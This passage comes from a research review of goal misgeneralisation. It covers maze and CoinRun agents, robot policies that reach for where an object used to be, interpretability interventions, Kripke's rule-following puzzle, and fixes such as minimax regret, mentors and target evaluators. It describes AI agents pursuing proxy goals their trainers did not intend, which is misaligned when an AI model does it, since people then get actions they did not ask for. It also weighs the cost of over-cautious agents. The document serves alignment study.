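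The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, they saw high activations wherever the cheese was. To test whether the 11 channels affected behaviour, they replaced the activations in them with those from a different maze. The agent's most probable action where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

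Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768, setting it to a high value at a chosen position in one of the 11 channels, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit gave the agent a new destination but no route, so it still had to find its way through the maze. This is good evidence that the agent had something like a goal, because a fixed set of reactions like those in the DistShift tree could not be redirected by changing a single position.

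These edits gave only partial control over the agent. The researchers scored each square by the typical probability of the actions that lead straight to it, with 1 meaning the agent always took the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. Squares far from the route to the corner were harder to target.

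In another experiment, the researchers recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar adjustment for the corner drew the agent towards the corner, while subtracting it changed little. Subtracting the cheese adjustment and adding the corner one at the same time produced both effects.

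The two tendencies are therefore at least partly separate, and the researchers could change one without cancelling a change to the other. But adding and subtracting did not have opposite effects, so the tendencies can't simply be turned up and down. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. The word "goal" fits how the agent navigates to a position, but its choice of position depends on a set of cues. The researchers found a similar dependence on distance in over a dozen other networks, but they studied the channels in detail only in this one.

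### An arm that returns to the old place

The same question arises for robot policies that are given instructions in words. Fang and colleagues found policies that acted on the scene regardless of the instruction, and Chen and colleagues found that an instruction could trigger a familiar routine. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared these explanations in six vision-language-action models (VLAs) and then intervened inside one of them.

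The policies had learned to pick up groceries in the simulated LIBERO scenes. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, and counted the requested object as reached if the gripper closed on it. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six policies went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the object. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the object in 42.

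That test cannot show whether the arm went to the old place because of the scene or the instruction, since both were associated with that place. In another test, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, which had stood somewhere else in the demonstrations for that object. The scene, the instruction and the object's current position were then each associated with a different place. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

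| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first three policies' habit a scene shortcut. The other three had an instruction shortcut, in which they responded to an object's name by moving the arm to where that object used to be. An observer who had seen the policies only with the objects swapped would have concluded that all six followed the same rule.

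One explanation for the instruction shortcut is that these policies can no longer find a named object in an image. The researchers tested this by examining attention, which lets one part of a network draw information from another. After moving an object, they measured how strongly the words of its name drew on the image patches that showed it. In π0.5, the figure was 6.4 times the average for the whole image, but 1.3 times when the instruction named a different object. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average. The two models already differed in this way before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO.

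π0.5's attention followed the moved object, but its arm usually went to the object's old position. The paper's title refers to this mismatch. Attention shows only where a network draws information from, so the information about the object's position might have had no effect on the arm, or something else might have outweighed its effect.

### Blocking one route at a time

An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. The image patches can take up information from the words and pass it to the part of the model that produces actions, or that part can use the words directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, leaving the images and instruction unchanged, and ran 200 episodes with swapped objects under each condition.

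| Route blocked | Reaches moved object | Closes at old place | Completes task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first row has 29 reaches instead of 42 because the researchers left out reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood where other tasks had taught the arm to go, so a reach could have come from another habit. The last column still includes successes in those tasks, so it can exceed the number of reaches.

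Blocking the route through the image eliminated the 29 reaches towards the object, so the policy must have been using the object's position. Blocking the direct route more than doubled those reaches and nearly halved the returns to the old place. The same instruction was therefore pulling the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old place through the direct route.

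A further experiment helped clarify what the direct route carries. In a task with orange juice, the researchers blocked the route through the image and gave the direct route the instruction for another object. The gripper first closed where that other object used to be in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the direct route carried nothing.

In the original scenes, with every object in its usual place, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route. Finding the object and remembering its place led to the same movement in these scenes, so training did not favour either. The two led to different movements only after the swap.

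Blocking the direct route in π0 made no difference. The gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never on the moved object. π0's attention does not follow the object, so the old habit may have had no competing signal to override. The two policies make the same mistake for different reasons, which a test of behaviour alone would not have revealed.

These experiments are the clearest evidence here that two learned tendencies can compete within one agent. "Go to the soup" and "go to where the soup used to be" each describe some of π0.5's movements, but each is wrong about many others. Neither is enough to predict what happens when a researcher blocks a route inside the network. However, the evidence comes from one policy in five simulated tasks, and blocking a route makes the network run in a way it never did in training.

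### Turning the evidence into a correction

Zhang and colleagues used the two routes to correct the policy without retraining it. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in small steps. At each step, their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, calculates the refinement *v* as usual, and again with each route blocked. The differences give the effect of the route through the image (v_g) and of the direct route (v_d). The method then strengthens the first and removes the second:

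ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. To calculate v_g, they blocked only the main camera's access to the names of objects.

In an invented example, positive numbers mean movement towards the object and negative numbers mean movement towards its old place. Suppose the route through the image contributes +1, the direct route contributes −3, and the arm would otherwise stay still. The ordinary policy moves the arm by −2, and the corrected policy moves it by −2 + 5 × 1 − 1 × (−3) = 6. Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, instead amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. With a strength of 1.5, it would move the arm by 1.5 × (−2) = −3, which is further in the wrong direction.

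The results, in per cent, show a similar contrast. The first two rows cover ten tasks with swapped objects.

| Measure | π0.5 alone | Counterfactual Action Guidance | Pathway-Separated Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches moved object | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
| Completes task with moved object | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Completes original tasks | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

Amplifying the whole instruction reduced the number of attempts that reached the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the other attempts ended at the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

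The researchers chose *a* and *b* partly using tasks that also appear in these results, but reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in episodes whose tasks and starting arrangements were not used for that choice. The gains varied widely between objects. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, but there was no gain for the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right object. On π0, the same method produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and completed no tasks, as one would expect if it can only strengthen an existing ability.

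Distance also mattered. In a separate set of scenes, with objects more than 30 centimetres from their usual place, the method raised reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing v_g with a push in the true direction of the object raised them to 81%. The policy's own signal usually pointed the right way but was often too weak.

### What makes it one rule and not another?

Even complete knowledge of a network would leave part of the question open. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this part about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.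 All the sums the person did before this one are consistent with both plus and quus.

Goodman's puzzle about green and grue emeralds concerns which hypothesis the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic asks whether there is any fact about which rule a person was following when they added numbers. An instruction in the person's mind, such as "count the two groups together", does not settle this, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. A more promising reply is that the person was already disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke objects that people have only finite dispositions and are disposed to make mistakes. What someone is disposed to answer does not determine which answer would be correct.

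A trained policy's weights determine how probable each action is for any image and instruction, including ones that nobody has tried. Whether the household robot would fetch a tomato is therefore a fact about its network, even if the only practical way to find out is to show it a tomato. The weights do not determine whether fetching the tomato is a mistake. Kripke similarly argues that whether a machine's odd result counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. When π0.5 closes its gripper where the soup used to be, the direct route explains the movement, but the movement is an error because of the instruction and the trainers' intentions.

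More than one description of what a network has learned can fit every test so far, so naming it also involves a choice. Mini and colleagues call their 11 channels "cheese-tracking", and swapping activations between mazes showed that the position of the cheese matters. The swaps do not show whether the channels would respond equally to another object of the same colour, which would have to be tested by putting one in the maze.

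## How far can it be predicted and prevented?

Suppose trainers want a household robot to tidy rooms without picking up glass objects. It earns a reward for each object it puts in a basket and a penalty each time it lifts a glass one. After training, it tidies every room and leaves the glass alone. The trainers still don't know which other objects it will leave, or which glass objects it would pick up.

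To find out, they can list the features that coincided with glass in training, then build test scenes in which those features no longer occur together. If they want an answer before training the robot, they have to forecast its behaviour from the training they plan.

### Listing the features that coincide

In this robot's training rooms, every glass object is a clear drinking glass on a shelf, and nothing else is clear, cup-shaped or on a shelf. A person who inspects the rooms will probably notice these three features but may miss others. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of their maze agents' behaviour to the fact that a yellow line is visible in the green channel, a feature few people would have listed.

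Software can suggest which features an agent may be following. Langosco and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel of a CoinRun image influenced the network's estimate of future reward. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes also highlighted enemies and saws. This was good reason to suspect the wall, but it didn't prove that the agent was heading for it, and the agent ran straight through the wall when it could. If the policy is a small decision tree, people can read the features from it directly, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) shows for an agent that had not learned its general goal.

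### A test plan for glass

For each feature on the list, the trainers need a glass object that lacks only that feature and another object that has only that feature.

| Feature | Glass object without it | Other object with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Milk-white drinking glass on the shelf | Clear plastic ruler on the floor |
| Cup-shaped | Clear glass paperweight on the shelf | Steel mug on the floor |
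| On a shelf | Clear drinking glass on the floor | Wooden block on the shelf |

A robot that has learned the taught rule leaves the three glass objects and picks up the other three. A robot that avoids clear things picks up the milk-white glass, leaves the ruler and gets the other four scenes right.

These six scenes are not enough. Suppose the robot gives an object one point for each of the three features and leaves anything with at least two points. Every glass object in the table has two points and every other object has one, so this robot passes all six tests without responding to glass. Two more scenes would expose the error, because the robot would leave a clear plastic cup that is on the shelf (three points) and pick up a milk-white glass marble from the floor (no points).

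With three features that each have two possible values, and a choice of glass or another material, there are 16 possible kinds of object. With ten features there are 2,048, which is too many to build, so the trainers have to guess which combinations matter.

The trainers also need to know why the robot left an object. It may have been unable to grip the marble, for example. A copy of the robot trained without the penalty should pick up all eight objects, and any object it can't lift is useless for testing the rule. If the plastic cup and the drinking glass look identical to the camera, no training on those images can teach the robot to treat them differently, so the trainers have to choose which mistake they prefer.

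In some cases, trainers must decide what they meant by a rule before they can judge whether a robot has generalised it correctly. For example, if a robot is taught not to pick up glasses, they must decide whether lifting a tray with a glass on it counts. If the rule is meant to prevent breakages, they may be pleased when the robot also leaves a china cup alone.

Forecasting the results of training in advance would require something like Brown and Young's latent policy gradients method, which they have tested only in simple mazes.

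### Breaking the coincidence

Once trainers know which features coincide, they can add training cases in which one appears without the other. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by training a series of agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels, which still meant about 2,000 of the 100,000, made agents much less likely to run past it in the test, and larger shares helped more.

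Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The trained agent could then collect coins anywhere. The training positions therefore only had to make running to the end an unreliable way to earn the reward, and did not have to include every position the agent would meet later.

How many exceptions an agent needs depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share in three grid worlds:

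- In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, agents needed exceptions in about 10% of levels.
- In a version of Keys and Chests, they also needed about 10%.
- In a maze with the cheese usually on a dish, 1% was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead.

Training for much longer made agents in the dish maze slightly less dependent on exceptions.

This method corrects only the errors caused by coincidences that the trainers remove from the training cases. Adding milk-white glasses to the shelves would teach the robot that glass doesn't have to be clear, but the robot could still learn to avoid anything on a shelf. The added cases can also introduce new coincidences, for instance if all the milk-white glasses have a blue rim.

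### Searching for worlds where the agent does badly

A program can look for useful exceptions without knowing which proxy the agent follows. It needs a measure of how badly the agent is doing, and a low score is not enough, because some levels are impossible. Regret compares the agent's score with the best possible score in the same level:

regret(π, θ) = best possible score in θ − score of π in θ

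Here π is the policy and θ is the level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. In the table's invented example, one policy always goes to the corner, and the other looks for the cheese but is slightly slow.

| | Cheese in corner (98% of levels) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Cheese walled in (1%) | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
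| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Look for the cheese | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Training for the highest average score favours a policy that goes to the corner, whereas training for minimax regret favours one that goes to the cheese, even if levels with the cheese elsewhere are very rare. The two policies have the same lowest score, because both score 0 when the cheese is walled in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case score can produce the wrong goal when some levels allow only low scores.

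They also prove that minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralisation in an ideal case. A perfect policy that can see the whole level has no regret in any level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. This excludes the corner policy in the table, because its regret would exceed ε in some levels.

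The proof assumes that the program can train the agent in levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions, and that the reward is correct in those levels. It also assumes that the program always finds the levels with the most regret. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short of this.

In practice, the researchers used programs that store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. One of these, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, all versions produced agents that went to the cheese when exceptions made up 1% of the levels, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL was given the exact regret, it worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception, the smallest share tested. It could also work with no exceptions at the start, provided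 its edits could create them.

The researchers calculated the exact regret by solving each level with a separate algorithm. Without that algorithm, the programs had to estimate the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. The program takes one chest as the best possible result and calculates a regret of zero, so it gives the level no priority even though the agent is missing two rewards.

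Both difficulties would be greater for the glass robot. Nobody can calculate the best possible score for tidying a real room, and a simulator without milk-white glass cannot produce the scene in which the robot's rule fails.

### Keeping several goals open

Concept extrapolation needs no rewards from the new situations. It aims to keep several goals that fit the training rewards until further evidence distinguishes between them. *CoinRun*, the replication study, tested a version developed by Aligned AI.

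After ordinary training, the agent moved mainly to the right through 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 time steps. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person could look at an image typical of each candidate and choose the correct one. After the coin candidate was chosen, this agent practised for 100,000 time steps with it as the reward.

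| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, pursues both candidates | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The prudent agent did better than the standard one without any human answer, and a single answer improved its performance further. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the agent with the chosen goal went back for the coin.

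However, the method had access to images from the altered levels before the test, whereas a robot that first encounters milk-white glass in somebody's kitchen would have no such images. The study also gives no result for an agent trained on the altered levels with real rewards, so it is hard to judge how much improvement is possible beyond 71.70%. Because the algorithm is proprietary, it is difficult for others to test whether it would produce useful candidates in a more complex world. If the glass robot's two candidates were "leave clear things" and "leave things on shelves", the person would have to choose between two wrong rules.

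### Asking a mentor

An agent could instead ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right. A mentor agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

The researchers compared several rules for when the agent should ask for help, using 1,000 levels. Some rules made the agent ask when it was uncertain which action to take. Others used a separate network to detect unusual images, or unusual activity inside the agent's own network. The agent collected more coins under each of these rules than it did without help.

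The agent usually asked for help too late. Under the rules based on uncertainty, it asked most often at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than these rules and about as well as asking in response to unusual images or activity. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

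To see what better timing could achieve, they trained controllers on the altered levels to decide when to call the mentor. Training on the altered levels would be unrealistic in most applications, but it showed that much better results were possible. A controller that saw the screen called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that saw only the agent's internal activity called the mentor 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, usually near ledges.

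Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the second controller may have ignored information about the coin if ledges were easier to use. But their conclusion would explain the late requests. The coin was always by the wall in training, so the agent could earn every reward without telling the coin from the background, and an agent that can't tell them apart will not notice a coin in an unusual place.

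The same difficulty appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents never met the expert during training. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In many of the harder environments, even the best method did much worse than a controller trained under the test conditions.

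Theoretical work shows that such methods depend on a mentor's advice carrying over to similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that an action the mentor has said is safe is probably safe in similar situations too. The agent then only has to measure how far its current situation is from the nearest one it has asked about, and ask again if the distance is large.

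This makes the measure of similarity crucial, because the measure that causes a mistake can also hide it. If the glass robot represents objects mainly by whether they are clear, it will treat a milk-white glass as similar to the china bowls it has safely picked up, and it will not ask.

### Rejecting impossible targets

Some agents plan by imagining situations they could try to reach, called targets, and choosing among them. They can generate targets that look plausible but are impossible. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) adds a second network, an evaluator, to reject these. The evaluator works without retraining the original agent, as do Counterfactual Action Guidance and Pathway-Separated Guidance for robot policies.

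The test environment was a grid world where the agent must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. Some imagined targets could never occur, such as a picture of the world with no agent in it. Others were no longer possible, such as a situation without the sword after the agent had picked it up, because the agent cannot drop either item. In one planning agent, about 3% of imagined targets were of the first kind and 5% of the second.

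The evaluator learns how many steps, D, the agent needs to get from its current situation *s* to a target *g*. After each step, to a new situation *s′*, it updates its estimate:

D(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + D(*s′*, *g*)

The value is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends without success. For an impossible target, the estimate keeps rising until the agent rejects it.

The evaluator also has to learn from targets the agent will never reach. If it trained only on situations from the same episode, it would see few failures and might accept impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of its training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the generator.

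The agents trained on 50 layouts and were tested on new ones with varying amounts of lava. With the evaluator, they chose far fewer impossible targets and succeeded more often. The improvements were similar with another planning method and in a second grid world.

This is good evidence that the method prevents one kind of mistaken generalisation, in which a planner assumes that a target is reachable because it resembles ones that were. Zhao (2025) argues in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that rejecting bad targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation, while noting that the work did not start from that perspective. The argument holds when the wrong target is impossible, but the evaluator does not check whether a possible target is the one the trainers wanted. It would accept the corner of a maze, for example, because the corner is reachable whether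 or not the cheese is there.

### When two goals fit all of training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on any training method that cannot distinguish between two goals. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but this result is about goals in general.

Let *U* be the intended goal and *Ũ* another goal. Training is ambiguous between them if both have the same set of best policies under every condition used in training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every best policy for *Ũ* does very badly by the standard of *U*. When training is ambiguous and the goals diverge substantially, a training method that could return any agent that performs optimally in training could return one that pursues *Ũ* under new conditions.

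An agent that acts optimally for *U* in training and for *Ũ* everywhere else still performs optimally in training, so the method may return it. For example, "fetch the red ball" and "fetch the red thing" have the same best policies in the household robot's original training rooms, so a method that accepts any robot that always succeeds there can return one that fetches tomatoes.

The result shows that the method may return the wrong kind of agent, but it would be equally true if that happened once in a million runs or almost every time. To know how often it happens, we would need to know how likely the method is to return each of the agents that fit, which depends on the learner's inductive biases and on chance. The outcome was rare among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 white-line agents, only one of which was highly capable but strongly preferred the gem.

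A real learner may also be unable to produce some of the agents the result allows, such as a robot that switches to blue balls as soon as it leaves the training rooms.

Friedl and colleagues' result is compatible with the proof about minimax regret because the two make different assumptions. Minimax regret training can use levels in which the goals lead to different actions, which removes the ambiguity. Trainers who cannot create such levels need another basis for choosing between agents that behave identically in training, such as evidence from inside the agents' networks.

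### The cost of too much caution

Preventing an agent from extending a rule too far can also stop it from extending the rule where it should. If Hill and colleagues' lifting agent had treated every object it had not practised lifting as forbidden, it would never have lifted the helicopter, and its trainers would have had to train it on each object separately.

Asking for help also takes up an expert's time. Danesh and colleagues account for this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score for each step at which the expert takes over. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task scores about zero on average. They test each agent with several values of α because the burden of giving help varies between users.

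In a simple case, the robot should ask when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the cost of a question:

*p* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that acting alone would be a mistake, *H* is the harm the mistake would do and *c* is the burden of asking, on the same scale. If *H* is 20 for breaking a glass and *c* is 1, the robot should ask whenever *p* is above 5%. If *H* is only 0.5 for putting the wrong book in the basket, asking is never worthwhile. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and Trinh and colleagues' agent rarely asked at the coin, where it was about to make its mistake.

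Caution can even increase the danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that if an evaluator wrongly rejects a reachable target, the agent may choose a riskier one.

The glass robot's trainers therefore have to count both kinds of mistake. Suppose they test two versions with 100 glass objects and 900 others. The cautious version picks up one glass object but leaves 300 of the others on the floor. The bolder version picks up five glass objects and leaves 20 of the others. If the trainers give 20 penalty points for lifting a glass object and 1 for leaving any other object on the floor, the cautious version gets 320 points and the bolder version gets 120, so the bolder version is better. If they give 100 points for lifting a glass object, the totals are 400 and 520, and the cautious version is better.
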